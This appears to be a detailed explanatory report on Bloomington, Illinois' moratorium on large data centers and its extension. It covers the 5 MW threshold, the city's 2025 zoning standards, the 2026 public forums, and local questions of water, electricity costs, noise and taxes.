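# The proposed one-year extension of the data center moratorium in Bloomington, Illinois

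## The recommendation, the city and how a moratorium works

On 16 November 2026, the Planning Commission of Bloomington, Illinois, recommended that the city extend its moratorium on large data centers by one year (Seils, *Bloomington's Planning Commission recommends extending data center moratorium by a year*, 2026). The recommendation did not bind the City Council, which voted unanimously about a week later to extend the moratorium by two years instead (Seils, *Bloomington extends data center moratorium by 2 years*, 2026).

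Bloomington, a city of just under 80,000 people in central Illinois, is the seat of McLean County and adjoins the Town of Normal. Each of the three governments writes its own land-use rules. Bloomington and Normal both adopted six-month pauses on data centers in May 2026. The county adopted detailed zoning rules in June but no pause, as WGLT, the local public radio station, reported in *McLean County Board approves restrictive data center zoning requirements* (2026). The difference matters because the possible project that started the debate concerned land next to Bloomington but outside the city limits.

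### Who decides in Bloomington

The City Council is the elected legislature. Its members represent wards, and only they can adopt, change or extend a moratorium or amend the zoning code. They usually discuss a new idea first at a monthly Committee of the Whole meeting, where they do not vote but can ask city staff to draft an ordinance for a later meeting. The moratorium began this way, according to WGLT's *Bloomington City Council members signal support for 6-month data center moratorium* (2026).

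Mayor Dan Brady can put ordinances before the council and votes to break ties. He did both on the night the council adopted the moratorium, for an unrelated change to meeting rules, according to WGLT's *Bloomington approves 6-month moratorium on data centers* (2026). The city manager, Jeff Jurgens, is an employee whose performance the council reviews and whose pay it sets. He speaks for the staff who prepare the ordinances.

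The Planning Commission is not part of this chain of command. Under the city code, it has 10 members, all residents, whom the mayor appoints with the council's approval. They serve three-year terms, with a limit of three in a row. Their main work is to hold public hearings on proposed changes to the zoning code and send the council a report and a recommendation. Anyone may testify. Members may not vote if the outcome might affect their property, income or business. A quorum is a majority of serving members, and a motion passes with a majority of those voting. When all 10 seats are filled, six members make a quorum, so four votes can be enough to produce a recommendation, which does not bind the council.

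### What a data center does, and what the pause stops

A data center is a building that houses computer servers for storing and processing data, with the power and cooling they need. The *Bloomington City Zoning Code* defines it as "a building or a group of buildings" used primarily to house computer systems. The definition excludes a server room inside an ordinary office building. Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so they need cooling whenever they run, and some cooling systems use a lot of water.

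Artificial intelligence has raised demand for large sites especially. FOX6 News noted in *Milwaukee City Plan Commission approves data center moratorium* that products such as chatbots need large amounts of computing power to train and operate. Training a big model keeps thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks or months, which favors putting many servers in one place. Answering users' requests adds a load that grows with the number of users. The industry calls a very large data center, often one built for cloud computing or AI, "hyperscale". The term has no fixed numerical meaning, so a government that wants to regulate hyperscale centers must set its own numerical threshold.

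A moratorium is a temporary halt on accepting or approving applications while a government writes rules. Aurora, another Illinois city that paused data centers, describes it in *New Data Center and Warehouse Regulations* as a planning tool that allows time to write fair rules. Aurora had no data center standards and treated the buildings as warehouses, whereas Bloomington had adopted standards a year earlier and wanted time to replace them.

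Bloomington's moratorium blocks data centers above the threshold at the first step by not letting anyone submit an application, as McIntyre explained in *bloomington places six month moratorium on data center projects* (2026). A developer can still talk to landowners, study a site or negotiate with a utility, since none of that needs a zoning application.

The pause also doesn't affect existing businesses, which is normal for a moratorium. The City of Mattoon's *City Council Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026) makes the same point to residents about a similar measure in that Illinois city. Bloomington already has smaller data centers. Jurgens told WGLT, for its *City of Bloomington lays out general timeline for data center moratorium* (2026), that he had not heard as many people worry about those and that they "do not use the same amount of resources." Developers can still apply to build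 new centers below the threshold under the existing code. The pause in neighboring Normal had no size threshold when the council there adopted it, so it would have blocked small projects that Bloomington would consider.

Some moratoriums run for a fixed term, but Milwaukee's proposal was for one year or until the city amended its zoning code. In Champaign County, Illinois, which adopted a 12-month pause in April 2026, a member of the county's data center task force argued that a longer term would do little harm because the pause would end as soon as the county finished its ordinance. NPR Illinois' *Champaign County Board approves 1-year data center moratorium* (2026) also quotes the reply from Krissy Webber, a roofers' union official, that past a certain point "more time doesn't mean better policy." Bloomington had much the same disagreement in November.

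### How large is 5 megawatts?

The threshold for Bloomington's pause is a design capacity of 5 megawatts (MW). A megawatt is a rate of electricity use equal to one million watts. News reports differ on whether the pause covers a center of exactly 5 MW. According to WGLT's account of the May vote, it covers any facility designed for a capacity "greater than 5 megawatts", while McIntyre and WGLT's later report on the timeline give the threshold as 5 megawatts or more.

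A center that drew 5 MW without interruption for the 8,760 hours of a year would use

5 MW × 8,760 hours = 43,800 megawatt-hours.

A data center at the threshold, running at full capacity all year, would use as much electricity as 4,380 homes at 10 megawatt-hours each, a round number close to the national average. At 8.76 megawatt-hours each, a steady draw of one kilowatt, it would equal 5,000 homes. A city of Bloomington's size has perhaps 35,000 homes, so the first figure is about an eighth of them. Real centers rarely run at full capacity all year. At 70 percent, the center would use 30,660 megawatt-hours, or as much as about 3,100 homes at the 10 megawatt-hour rate. As WGLT words it, the threshold applies to designed capacity, so it would cover a center built for 6 MW even if it never drew more than 3.

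Bloomington's 5 MW threshold is still small for the electricity system. In Lisle, a suburb west of Chicago, Cloud Centers LLC proposed a 50 MW data center of 256,000 square feet on an 18-acre former factory site, Shaw Local reported. At full load it would use 438,000 megawatt-hours a year, as much as 43,800 homes at the same rate, which is more homes than Bloomington has. Commonwealth Edison, the utility that serves northern Illinois, applies its special tariffs for large projects starting at 50 MW, ten times Bloomington's threshold, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Those tariffs cover the utility's costs for engineering, planning and materials that it must order long in advance.

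City officials and local reporters have often called the measure a pause on "hyperscale" data centers. The label is a little misleading, because the pause also stops a 10 or 20 MW building, which would be modest by industry standards. The city may want that. A low threshold keeps mid-sized projects from going ahead under the old rules, but it also delays some projects that few residents had in mind when they objected.

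Other governments have measured size by floor area. Champaign County's pause covers facilities with at least 10,000 square feet of processing area, and Mattoon's covers new developments larger than 21,780 square feet, or half an acre. The Lisle plan, at about 195 watts per square foot, allows a rough comparison between floor area and power. At that ratio, 5 MW would fit in about 25,600 square feet, which is close to Mattoon's threshold. Champaign County's threshold would correspond to about 2 MW, but the true figure is probably higher because processing area is only part of a building.

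A floor-area rule limits power use imprecisely because the ratio of power to floor area varies. Denser equipment puts more power, and more heat, into the same room. A limit in megawatts restricts power directly, but a planner cannot check it by measuring the building, and the owner can increase the building's capacity after it opens by installing more equipment. Rush County (2026), in Indiana, uses both measures in its standards, defining its smallest class of data center as under 50,000 square feet "and/or" under 5 MW. At Lisle's ratio, those two limits differ by nearly a factor of two, so whether some data centers belong in that class would depend on whether the rule is read as "and" or "or".

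### The standards of 2025

A moratorium suspends applications but leaves the zoning code in place. If Bloomington's moratorium expired before the council adopted new standards, a developer could apply under the existing ones. The council adopted those on 28 April 2025, when it added a definition of data centers and a section of rules for them to the code. According to Cities 92.9, a local radio station, the city described them as its first zoning standards for data centers, covering site design, buffering, traffic circulation, parking and noise.

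The full text, hosted on eCode360, mostly covers building appearance and truck access. A developer needs administrative site plan approval. A wall facing a public street must change in material, color, texture or pattern about every 150 feet, or have windows, doors or similar features covering at least 30 percent of its surface. False windows count toward the 30 percent. The main entrance must stand out from the rest of the front. On large sites, the rules for other outward-facing walls apply only to the first row of buildings visible from outside. Cooling towers and other rooftop structures may exceed the district's height limit, up to 65 feet. The site must have 1.5 parking spaces per employee, and a 26-foot truck must be able to turn around at a secure gate without backing onto the road.

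The required buffer can be narrower than 100 feet, because the rule calls for a natural strip of at least 100 feet or 10 percent of the lot's width or depth, whichever is *less*. A lot 400 feet deep needs only 40 feet at the front and back, and the full 100 feet applies only once the lot's width or depth reaches 1,000 feet. The section also sets no minimum distance from homes, though the same article of the code requires asphalt plants to be at least 2,000 feet from a dwelling's lot line and car washes to be at least 120 feet from a residential district.

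The noise standards are much stricter, at least on paper. Low-frequency noise may not exceed 50 decibels at the lot line, 35 decibels at 25 feet beyond it and 30 decibels, roughly a whisper, at 50 feet. Sound from a compact source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so noise from a cooling unit 200 feet inside the lot line would drop only about 2 decibels over those 50 feet. To meet the 30-decibel limit, the unit could produce no more than about 32 decibels at the lot line, which would make the 50-decibel limit there irrelevant. The section does not define which frequencies count as low or how to weight them, so a developer and a neighbor could easily get different readings from the same machine. It also does not require a sound study before construction, although the code lets the city demand one, at the applicant's expense, for a commercial wind turbine.

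If a developer cannot meet one of the standards, the code allows the city to waive it through a special use permit. The Zoning Board of Appeals, a separate seven-member body, holds a public hearing on the request, and the council then decides. The 2025 rules are therefore partly negotiable, but only through a public process.

The larger gaps are subjects the section omits. It has no rule on how much water a center may use or where its electricity comes from. It does not mention backup generators, although the code's definition says data centers generally have backup power. Rush County limits generator testing to weekday hours and requires 48 hours' notice to adjacent owners. Bloomington's section also does not require an owner to remove an abandoned center, although the same article gives owners of disused wind and solar installations 120 days to take them down.

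The 2025 rules also set no cap on size. Their definition covers everything from small systems on vacant city lots to hyperscale campuses that need "as much infrastructure support as a small town", and the same standards apply to all of them, apart from the allowance for inner buildings on large sites. The rules may be adequate for a small center, since existing water mains and power lines can probably serve it. For a campus, they regulate the walls and parking but leave water and power supply to other laws and to whatever the city can negotiate. Residents at the mayor's forums in May 2026 wanted stronger standards for data centers' environmental and infrastructure effects, according to a city spokeswoman cited by the television station WMBD.

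## April to June 2026: a possible project and a six-month pause

Public opposition to data centers in Bloomington first formed over a site where, according to the city, nobody had proposed one. The City Council's agenda for 23 March 2026 included an agreement with Central Illinois Regional Airport and CES Farm, LLC, concerning 375 acres in southeast Bloomington, south of the intersection of Ireland Grove and Abraham roads. Mayor Brady announced at the start of the meeting that the item was off the agenda. Ten of the 11 people who spoke that night still objected to a data center there, according to WGLT's *Residents bring objections to the idea of a data center to Bloomington* (2026).

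Under the agreement, the city would have applied for a state grant on the owners' behalf, and the owners would have covered the local share of the cost. The grant would have paid for environmental and survey data, which could help the parties plan better road access and make the site more attractive as an industrial park. City staff mentioned an industrial park in their memo to the council, but not a data center. Resident Alan Leger told the council that the land use plan for the project included a "technology park". Residents had some reason to distrust such terms. WGLT's *Bloomington plans public conversation about data centers soon* (2026) noted that a developer hoping to build a data center in Pekin, another central Illinois city, had used the words "industrial park".

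Two days after the meeting, the local radio station WZND reported the rumor as fact. Its *Bloomington City Council hears concerns over potential data center* (2026) called the postponed item "a proposal for a data center". The staff memo contradicts that, as did the airport's marketing manager, Melissa Beaver, who told WGLT that nobody was discussing a development agreement for the site, for a data center or anything else. The city's spokeswoman said staff had pulled the item so the airport could finish reviewing it. The airport and the city both had an interest in calming people down, but staff had written the memo before anyone objected, so it is the better evidence.

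Despite the denials, people on social media claimed in April that a data center proposal, or an annexation for one, would come before the council on 11 or 18 May. On 17 April the city said it had no plans to present a proposal in May, in a statement quoted in WGLT's *Bloomington refutes online reports of planned data center, plans public forums* (2026). Although the city had denied plans for a particular site, it acknowledged in the same statement "growing interest in our area from various businesses", including data companies.

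### What officials confirmed

Council member Abby Scott had said in March that developers had approached the city and that their interest was serious enough to start a public conversation. In an interview at the end of April, city manager Jurgens said the city had received multiple inquiries over several years and now had "active interest" (WGLT, *Bloomington city manager says public exploration of data center issue is only*, 2026). In mid-May, officials acknowledged "potential interest" in a hyperscale data center on land adjacent to Bloomington, according to Stock's *Bloomington to consider temporary moratorium on data centers* (2026).

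The local reports from March to June do not identify the possible project's developer, parcel, acreage or capacity in megawatts, and they mention no application or annexation request. They also do not say whether the interest in land next to the city came from one of the earlier callers. Cities 92.9 wrote that officials had "recently" become aware of the interest and that Brady held public forums in response. However, Brady had promised forums in a 17 April statement prompted by online rumors.

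Jurgens did not think any location inside the city limits would suit a large data center, so any such project would probably be outside them. Land there falls under McLean County's zoning, and WGLT's *Bloomington residents speak out against data centers at public forum* (2026) reported in May that the county was not considering any data centers. Jurgens presumed that a developer who wanted city water would seek annexation, which would make the land part of Bloomington and subject to its code. He was not keen on the prospect, and said the city could not hand anyone "an unlimited hose to our lakes" when its water was limited.

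If he was right about annexation, the council would have control over projects that needed city water, because their developers would have to go to the council first. But a developer might not need city water. A 2025 state law lets the local water reclamation district sell treated wastewater to businesses within 50 miles, and some cooling systems can use it. A data center outside the city that bought its water from the district would need the county's approval but would not be subject to Bloomington's moratorium.

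In some places, officials negotiating with data center companies have signed nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), which bar them from revealing a developer's identity or plans. Jurgens said that approach would not work in Bloomington and that he could not imagine keeping "anything secret from the public". A week later, at the first forum, a resident asked him to name the companies that had approached the city. He replied that he had no specific entities he could share. His answer does not prove that there was an NDA, and cities often keep early inquiries private, but it left residents debating a project whose size, site and owner they did not know.

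### The forums of 6 May

Brady and Jurgens led two public forums at the Bloomington Center for the Performing Arts on Wednesday, 6 May. Cities 92.9 and WMBD both gave the date as 2 May, which is almost certainly wrong. Brady had announced the 6 May date at a council meeting in April, according to WGLT's *Bloomington sets date for data center discussion; council disagrees over streetscape change* (2026), and the WGLT reporter who covered the afternoon session wrote that it was on a Wednesday, whereas 2 May was a Saturday. Cities 92.9 and WMBD used the same quotation from Jurgens, so the error may have come from a shared source.

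About 70 people attended the 2 p.m. session, according to a WGLT count that did not include the second session at 6 p.m. Of the afternoon speakers, 23 opposed a data center, one was unsure and one was in favor.

Most opponents worried mainly about water, after a drought earlier in the year. Dale Nafziger, a former business owner, said he did not know why a city with water problems was "even talking about this". Others objected to the loss of farmland. Wayne Karplus of Bloomington argued that a data center, if there had to be one, should go on a brownfield, which is abandoned or underused land that may be contaminated. He suggested the former rail yards on the west side. That would spare farmland, but it seems to conflict with Jurgens's view that no site within the city was suitable. Zach Gittrich raised a concern that zoning standards on noise or setbacks would not address. He wanted to know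 how a data center would use AI, and said the city should not give it land, power and water unless the city could guarantee that the use was good.

The one supporter was Bill Clark, a retired information technology worker who had found an AI coding assistant useful. He thought AI was inevitable and that Bloomington should take the opportunity if it came, but he did not want an unregulated project. He liked what he had heard of the POWER Act, a bill in the Illinois legislature on the energy, water and environmental effects of data centers, and asked whether a center could be "built properly".

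Craig Gates of Bloomington made perhaps the most useful complaint for the city. He said someone who wanted to build a hospital would have to persuade residents that it would help them, yet nobody had tried to persuade them about a data center. No developer had been named, so nobody could make promises about jobs or cooling equipment or be held to them. Brady had hoped to bring in a couple of neutral people who knew about data centers, but he and Jurgens ran the sessions themselves.

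A weekday afternoon audience is a poor sample of a city of nearly 80,000, and some of the speakers came from Normal and Heyworth. Several speakers asked for a moratorium. Champaign County had adopted one the month before. Within about a week, city staff said they would propose one for Bloomington.

### The council's reasons

The council discussed the idea on 18 May at its monthly nonvoting meeting. Around 30 members of the public came. Fourteen spoke, all against data centers and for a pause of at least six months, and another 15 people had sent emails against data centers, according to WGLT. Added to the speakers of 23 March and the afternoon of 6 May, that makes 47 opponents out of 50, though some people may have spoken more than once. Despite two months of denials, Ruth Burke, who farms in Old Town Township, said the idea of a data center in southeast Bloomington, about a mile away, made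 her reconsider investing in her farm. She warned the council that data centers might be the top issue for voters at the next election.

All the council members supported a moratorium, but they wanted different things from it. Cody Hendricks mostly regretted the delay, saying it "would have been an easy vote months ago". Michael Mosley, who had sat in the audience at the forum, wanted to use the time to bring in experts. He asked what type of data center might fit the community, what protections its infrastructure needed, and how to balance economic development against demand for power and water. Michael Straza, who had also been at the forum, agreed and focused on water, saying the city would have to find another source "no matter what".

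Sheila Montney had fewer questions. She described driving past a 1,500-acre data center that stretched for 2.8 miles, and said Bloomington should not "ever entertain" hyperscale development of that type. The audience applauded. Her example was four times the size of the airport site that had started the rumors, and someone could agree with her completely and still welcome a center of 10 or 20 megawatts. Mosley had assumed in his questions that some kind of data center might be acceptable, but his colleagues could vote with him in May without deciding whether they agreed.

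There was also a practical reason to act before anyone applied. In research for its own rules, the City of Aurora listed "Bloomington" among the communities that permit data centers by right, meaning that a project that meets the written standards does not need a discretionary vote. The list gives no state for Bloomington but does give one for the Indiana city next to it, so this is probably Bloomington, Illinois. The 2025 standards also suggest that data centers are permitted by right there, since they require administrative approval of a site plan. Under such a system, a developer who owned suitable land in the city could insist on approval under rules that the council already thought too weak, and the city could not refuse because of public opposition.

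### The terms of the May moratorium

The council unanimously adopted the moratorium on 26 May after little debate. The pause was to last six months and cover facilities designed for more than 5 megawatts, and Jurgens said the council could extend it. The city had to hold at least two public hearings during the pause, but the terms as WGLT reported them did not require the council to finish new rules before it ended.

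News reports word the threshold in two ways, and "more than 5 megawatts" is better supported than "5 megawatts or more," though not certain. Seils used the first wording again when the council extended the pause in November, and the summer reports that used the second were describing the centers loosely, by the energy they use. The difference would matter only to a developer who designed a data center for exactly 5 megawatts, which a published limit gives developers a reason to do.

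WGLT reported that the pause would last six months but gave no end date. Six months from the day of the vote is 26 November 2026. Normal's parallel pause was to run through 30 November, according to *Normal to vote on 6-month data center moratorium* (Stock, 2026). Normal's mayor said no data center operator had contacted the town.

### The plan for the six months

At the meeting on 26 May, Scott asked the city to start writing regulations immediately and named Aurora and McLean County as models. In June, Jurgens told WGLT that the Planning Commission would first hold a special meeting in late August with specialists in areas that a hyperscale center could affect, such as water and electricity. Residents, council members and commissioners could submit questions beforehand. When asked whether the city would filter the questions, Jurgens said it was ready for difficult ones. The two required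 hearings would probably follow at the commission's meetings on 1 October and 5 November.

By mid-July the city had scheduled the expert session for 26 August at 5 p.m., and the hearing dates were unchanged. Jurgens promised a panel with "different viewpoints" but had not said who would be on it, and said the city was also looking into whether it could legally ban data centers outright, according to Seils (2026), in *Bloomington sets date for public forum on data centers at BCPA*.

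The schedule was tight. The expert session would come halfway through the 184-day moratorium. Staff would then have five weeks to turn what they had heard into draft regulations for the first hearing, unless they started drafting earlier. A second hearing on 5 November would leave three weeks before the pause ended. The council normally meets on the second and fourth Mondays, so it would have two regular meetings in that time, on 9 and 23 November, to amend the draft and vote on it.

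Seils reported that the second hearing took place on Monday, 16 November, which was 11 days later than planned. That left the council one regular meeting before Thanksgiving to adopt new rules, extend the pause or let it lapse.

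## July and August 2026: what the city heard about water, power, noise and money

While city staff prepared the August session, Mayor Brady spoke with Mayors John Laesch of Aurora and Cohen Barnes of DeKalb, two northern Illinois cities that already have large data centers. Aurora has a 109-megawatt center owned by Dallas-based CyrusOne, and DeKalb has one owned by Meta. Brady discussed revenue and jobs with both mayors but gave no figures because they could vary by project, according to WGLT's *Bloomington mayor checks in with peers on data centers*. He called the number of jobs a "moving target". Construction might employ hundreds of people, but he did not know how many jobs would remain once a center opened. He had not yet asked either mayor how residents had reacted.

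Brady probably heard very different accounts from Barnes and Laesch. In April, Barnes had told state lawmakers that Meta had paid tens of millions of dollars in property and utility taxes, and that strict requirements might drive other companies away. Laesch told the same committee that people near Aurora's data centers described "a constant low frequency hum day and night", according to NPR Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers begin days of deep dives on data centers* (2026). Brady hoped the August panel would include members of a former state task force, which had included mayors like these. WGLT later named four panelists, none of them a mayor.

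### The forum of 26 August

Bloomington and Normal jointly held the three-hour forum at the Bloomington Center for the Performing Arts. *City And Town Announce Community Panel Discussion on Data Centers* (Davis, 2026) named Susan Saunders, a local media personality, as moderator. At least a couple hundred people came, most of them plainly opposed to data centers, according to WGLT's *Bloomington forum delves into details of data center impacts*.

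Two of the four panelists worked for environmental groups. Andrew Rehn is director of climate policy at Prairie Rivers Network, and Michael Brown runs the Ecology Action Center in Normal. Brown had said before the forum that his group was neither for nor against data centers. Brad Tietz, a director of government affairs at an industry group called the Data Center Coalition, was the only panelist whose job was to argue for them. Adam Zellner is president of Greener by Design, an energy consulting firm.

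Residents had sent in hundreds of questions. The City of Bloomington and Town of Normal's *Data Center Community Survey* said staff would sort them by topic and might combine them. It also let people submit questions during the event, but nobody could question the panel from the floor. Illinois People's Action, a group that campaigns against data centers in the region, said more than 400 people had signed its request for a different format. When the format stayed the same, the group's volunteers handed out more than 100 red cards for the audience to hold up when they did not believe a speaker.

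The panelists agreed that a town should set clear standards before it deals with a developer. Zellner added that the standards should include consequences for violations and require the data center to pay for independent experts to check compliance every year. The panelists disagreed mainly about electricity bills, and Rehn challenged a common assurance about water.

### Water: what "closed loop" leaves out

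In evaporative cooling, some of the water that carries the servers' heat turns to vapor and leaves through a cooling tower. Evaporating a gallon of water removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat. A 100-megawatt center at full load turns 2.4 million kilowatt-hours of electricity into heat each day, so removing all of it this way would take about 960,000 gallons. The tower also has to discharge some water to keep minerals from building up. Outside air can provide part of the cooling in cold weather, so water demand is highest in summer.

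Published estimates vary widely but are consistent with that calculation. Privette, in *The Water Footprint of Digital Infrastructure*, a University of Illinois presentation, gives 0.26 to 2.4 gallons for each kilowatt-hour the servers use. For a 100-megawatt center, that is about 0.6 to 5.8 million gallons a day. Wisconsin Public Radio, citing a study by the Alliance for the Great Lakes, reported 1 to 5 million gallons a day for a hyperscale center. GIJN reported that one Iowa center consumed 1 billion gallons in 2024, which is about 2.7 million a day.

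The Independent Tribune's *WATER RUSH* explains that a closed loop works like a car radiator. The same water picks up heat from the servers, cools down and goes around again. Developers often cite closed loops in response to worries about water, but Rehn pointed out at the forum that the heat still has to leave the building "in the air or in the water". A center needs very little water if its loop passes the heat to fans and dry radiators, but one that uses a cooling tower can evaporate a million gallons a day even though its loop is closed.

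The planned 1,800-megawatt campus in Joliet, southwest of Chicago, seems to rely on dry cooling. The company told the city it would use an average of 120,000 gallons of water a day, much of it for landscaping, according to WGLT's *As McLean County weighs data centers, Joliet's massive project puts water use* (2026). The Rivian car plant in Normal uses nearly twice as much. Evaporating all 120,000 gallons would remove less than 1 percent of the heat the campus would produce at full load, so nearly all the heat would have to go into the air. The water figure is the company's own projection, but Joliet's agreement caps average and maximum daily use.

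Dry cooling has a drawback, since closed-loop systems use less water but often need more energy, according to a webinar described in Prairie Rivers Network (2026). Power plants also use water. Privette estimates that they evaporate about 2 gallons for each kilowatt-hour they generate, though that water would not come from Bloomington's lakes.

### Bloomington's reservoirs

The city draws its water from Lake Bloomington and Evergreen Lake, which together hold about 20,500 acre-feet, or 6.7 billion gallons, according to Hanson Professional Services' *Dredging Investigation and Options for Lake Bloomington and Evergreen Lake* (2024). At the current average use of 10 million gallons a day, that would last about 22 months without rain if the city could draw out every gallon. The Bloomington Water Department's *Planning for the Future* describes the supply only as "over one year's worth".

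Bloomington's water supply is limited more by its lakes than by its treatment plants. The plants can handle just under 25 million gallons a day, and use peaks at about 17 million. A 2009 study put the lakes' safe yield, the amount they can reliably supply each day through a drought, at about 12 million gallons, as WGLT's *City of Bloomington testing waters before diving into possible new source* (2026) reported. That is 2 million gallons a day more than average use.

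| Use, loss or saving | Gallons a day | Share of the margin |
|---|---:|---:|
| Joliet campus, 1,800 MW, company estimate | 120,000 | 6% |
| Savings during Bloomington's drought appeal, January 2026 | 300,000 to 600,000 | 15% to 30% |
| 100 MW center cooled entirely by evaporation | 960,000 | 48% |
| Water unaccounted for in Bloomington's pipes | 2.5 million | 125% |
| Iowa center in 2024 | 2.7 million | 137% |

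The type of cooling therefore matters more than the size of the center. Bloomington could supply water to a dry-cooled campus far larger than anything officials have described, but one 100-megawatt center with cooling towers would use about half the margin.

The margin may already be smaller than the city wants. Its 2010 water plan called for a safe yield of 125 percent of average demand, according to WGLT's *Bloomington studies dredging Lakes Bloomington and Evergreen* (2024). With a yield of 12 million gallons, the city is at 120 percent. The same plan projected a yield of 13.3 million for 2030, which would put the city at 133 percent. The city must update the old survey to know which figure is more accurate. Bob Kohlhase of the Farnsworth Group, the city's consultant, told the council in June that a new study would need a year of data collection. City staff planned to propose one within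 a few months, so the council probably won't have a new figure before the second half of 2027.

Residents' worries about water followed a winter drought. On 2 January 2026, Lake Bloomington was about 5 feet low and Evergreen Lake about 3, a combined deficit of 8 feet, according to WGLT's *Bloomington requests voluntary water conservation during severe drought* (2026). The city asked people to use 5 percent less water, then raised the request to 10 percent in February, when the deficit reached 10 feet. Water use had fallen by 3 to 6 percent in the first month, Jurgens said in WGLT's *Bloomington increases water conservation request as drought persists* (2026). A 100-megawatt data center with evaporative cooling would have used more water than the city saved. The city withdrew its request on 20 March, and rain had brought the deficit down to 6.4 feet by early April, according to Warnecke's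 *March rains lift Bloomington's water supply out of drought conditions* (2026).

The city lost more water to leaks than most data centers would use. Meters did not account for 32 percent of the water pumped in the year to June 2025 and 25 percent in the following year. New water mains and new meters both contributed to the drop, but new meters can lower the figure by counting water more accurately, without saving any.

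Other water sources would be expensive. The consultants estimated that tapping the Mahomet Aquifer, a large underground source in central Illinois, would cost $75 million to $125 million. Dredging Lake Bloomington would cost about $45 million, and Hanson Professional Services calculated that it would add 1.11 million gallons a day to the safe yield over an 18-month drought. That is only slightly more than the 100-megawatt evaporative center would use. Treated wastewater is another possibility, but the state plumbing code and environmental rules still hinder widespread industrial use.

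### Electricity: who pays for a new load

Ameren Illinois delivers electricity to most of Bloomington. Corn Belt Energy, a customer-owned cooperative, also serves the area and buys its power through the Wabash Valley Power Alliance. Both utilities are on the grid run by the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which covers much of Illinois and parts of 14 other states. Commonwealth Edison (ComEd), in the Chicago area, is on a different grid, PJM.

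A large new customer can raise other people's bills even if it pays for all the power it uses. Grid operators hold auctions to make sure that enough power plants will be available at times of peak demand, and the most expensive plant they need generally sets the price for everyone. In a made-up example, customers need 1,000 megawatts of capacity at $50 per megawatt, so they pay $50,000. A data center then adds 50 megawatts of demand, and the grid operator has to accept a plant at $60 per megawatt. The data center pays $3,000, but the existing customers now pay $60,000, or 20 percent more, for the same capacity. Real auctions are more complicated, but the effect is the same when spare capacity is scarce.

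These costs cross city and state lines. Ameren Illinois's director of economic development, Eric Whitfield, told lawmakers that his customers share the costs of growth in Indiana, Missouri and Wisconsin, according to Capitol City Now. Jurgens made a similar point in WGLT's *More data center deliberation to come in Bloomington-Normal* (2026) and suggested that data centers might bring some of their own energy. Supporters cite this cost sharing as a reason to build locally, since residents may pay for distant centers without receiving any tax revenue from them. The argument is reasonable for capacity prices, because MISO's peak demand exceeds 120,000 megawatts and refusing one 100-megawatt center in Bloomington would barely change those prices.

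The other costs are for power lines and substations, and a single project can affect these more. If a utility builds them for a center that opens late, uses less power than planned or never opens, other customers may have to cover the unpaid costs. Alexander (2026) reported in *Pushback against proposed data centers intensifies* that Illinois Attorney General Kwame Raoul objected to two ComEd agreements with developers. He argued that the revenue the developers had committed to might not cover the cost of the new transmission facilities.

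Tietz agreed at the forum that data centers should pay their fair share, but said that "we don't allocate costs, utilities do". He also argued that new infrastructure could eventually lower rates. A grid has large fixed costs, so if a big customer pays more than the costs it adds, everyone else has less to pay. In IPM News' *Data center energy consumption raises concerns about long-term costs and reliability*, Jeff Conrad, who heads the Wabash Valley Power Alliance, said that a well-written contract could bring in fees that help hold down his members' costs. He had received close to 70 inquiries from data center operators and signed one contract.

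Rehn granted that this could happen but thought it unlikely while capacity is short. The evidence mostly supports him. The consulting firm E3 warned in a 2025 study for the Illinois Power Agency, the state office that buys power for residents and businesses, of energy shortages within the next decade unless Illinois acts. MISO expects data centers to use a fifth of its electricity by 2030. Tietz's argument still holds where lines and substations have spare capacity, so whether it applies depends on the site and contract.

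The Citizens Utility Board, a consumer group, has warned that electricity bills could rise by up to $70. Capitol City Now quoted its director as saying this was the monthly increase for a typical bill in the state, over 24 years. CBS News' *Naperville City Council to discuss controversial plan for data center* reported it as a forecast for the Chicago area over three years, which fits better with the ComEd price spike that the director cited as evidence. Bloomington's capacity price comes from a different auction, so the $70 forecast does not apply to bills there, and ComEd's special tariffs for large projects do not protect the city's residents. The Citizens Utility Board also says power prices across Illinois are close to 50 percent higher than two years ago, but that increase has several causes, including more electric vehicles.

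### Noise and diesel exhaust

Equipment that saves water can make a data center louder. Fans and chillers that release heat into the air may run day and night, often on the roof. In IPM News' *How Aurora and DeKalb are dealing with data centers*, John Curley, Aurora's chief development services officer, said that trees and ordinary barriers do little to block noise from machines 50 feet up. He said the noise sometimes seems to pass over the nearest houses and bother people a few blocks farther away.

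The forum audience grumbled when Brown described visiting a data center in Aurora, where he said the noise topped 90 decibels on a walking trail 200 feet away. That seems far too high for normal operation. Aurora now limits data centers to 56 decibels at the property line during the day and 46 from 7 p.m., and a 90-decibel sound has about 2,500 times the power of a 56-decibel one. When planners from the town of Normal visited CyrusOne's Aurora site on 2 July, nearby traffic was often louder than the data center. Brown may have visited before the company's work to reduce noise, or during a generator test. WGLT added that noise above 70 decibels is unsafe, but the federal guideline behind that number is a 24-hour average meant to prevent hearing loss over many years. Someone walking past would be in little danger, though neighbors could lose a lot of sleep at much lower levels.

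Distance is the most dependable way to reduce noise. Sound drops by 6 decibels with each doubling of distance, so a center that produces 56 decibels at 200 feet would produce about 34 at half a mile, before accounting for wind and terrain. DeKalb's Meta center is roughly a mile from the nearest homes. The IPM News reporter could not hear it, and the city manager said nobody had complained about noise. Meta's equipment might have caused trouble on a smaller site, and Bloomington's 2025 standards, which set no minimum distance from homes, would allow such a site.

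Backup generators are a separate source of noise and a data center's main source of local air pollution. Data centers keep them for power failures and test them regularly by running them. Most burn diesel, which produces soot and nitrogen oxides, and the World Health Organization's cancer agency classifies diesel exhaust as a cause of cancer. According to CBS News, opponents of a 36-megawatt project in Naperville, a suburb of Chicago, said it would have 24 large generators and store more than 70,000 gallons of diesel. The opponents had collected written opinions from 25 local doctors.

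How much exhaust people breathe depends on how long the generators run and how close they are. A generator that runs for an hour each month runs for 12 hours a year, and a long power failure can exceed that in a day. A guest on PBS's *At Issue with Mark Welp* described a data center in Aurora running its generators for days after a substation went down. CyrusOne's *Aurora, IL*, a page of notices to neighbors, shows that planned maintenance on 25 October 2025 lasted from the morning until 7:50 p.m. The City of Aurora now lets operators test only two generators at a time.

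Newer designs may avoid some of these problems. Endeavour Energy, which won approval in December 2025 for a second DeKalb data center, promises waterless cooling and non-diesel generators. Construction there could continue until 2032, so Bloomington cannot yet judge the results.

### Taxes and jobs

The best argument for data centers is their effect on property taxes. In Illinois, schools, cities and other local bodies each decide how much to collect and then divide it among property owners according to the value of their land and buildings. A valuable new building lets them collect more, charge everyone else less, or do some of both.

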